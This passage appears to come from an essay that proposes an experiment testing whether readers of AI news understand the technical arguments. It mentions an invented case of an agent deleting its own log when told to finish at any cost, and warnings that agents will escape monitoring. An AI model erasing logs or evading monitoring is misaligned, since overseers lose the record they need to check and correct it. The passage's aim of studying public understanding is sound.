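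AI Impacts asked participants whether they understood the argument they had read, but didn't ask them to explain it. A search found no study that tests whether readers of AI news can state the arguments afterwards. This is a serious gap because the main reason to print technical content is to let readers judge the danger for themselves. If they can't repeat or use any of it the next day, a quoted warning might serve them as well.

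Such a study would be cheap to run. Researchers could give one group a story that describes an experiment, such as the invented one about an agent that deleted its log only when told to finish no matter what. A second group would read a story of the same length in which an expert warns that agents will escape monitoring, and a third would read about something else. About 400 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of five percentage points between the groups' average estimates of the risk, if individual answers have the usual standard deviation of about 25 points.

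The estimates alone wouldn't show whether people understood the experiment, so the researchers should also ask everyone to explain in writing why an agent might delete its log, and whether removing the instruction would make the agent safer. A week later, they could tell all three groups that a new model had kept its log in every test, even when told to finish at any cost. People who had understood the experiment should recognise this as relevant good news and explain why. If readers of the warning did equally well, the technical details would have added little understanding.
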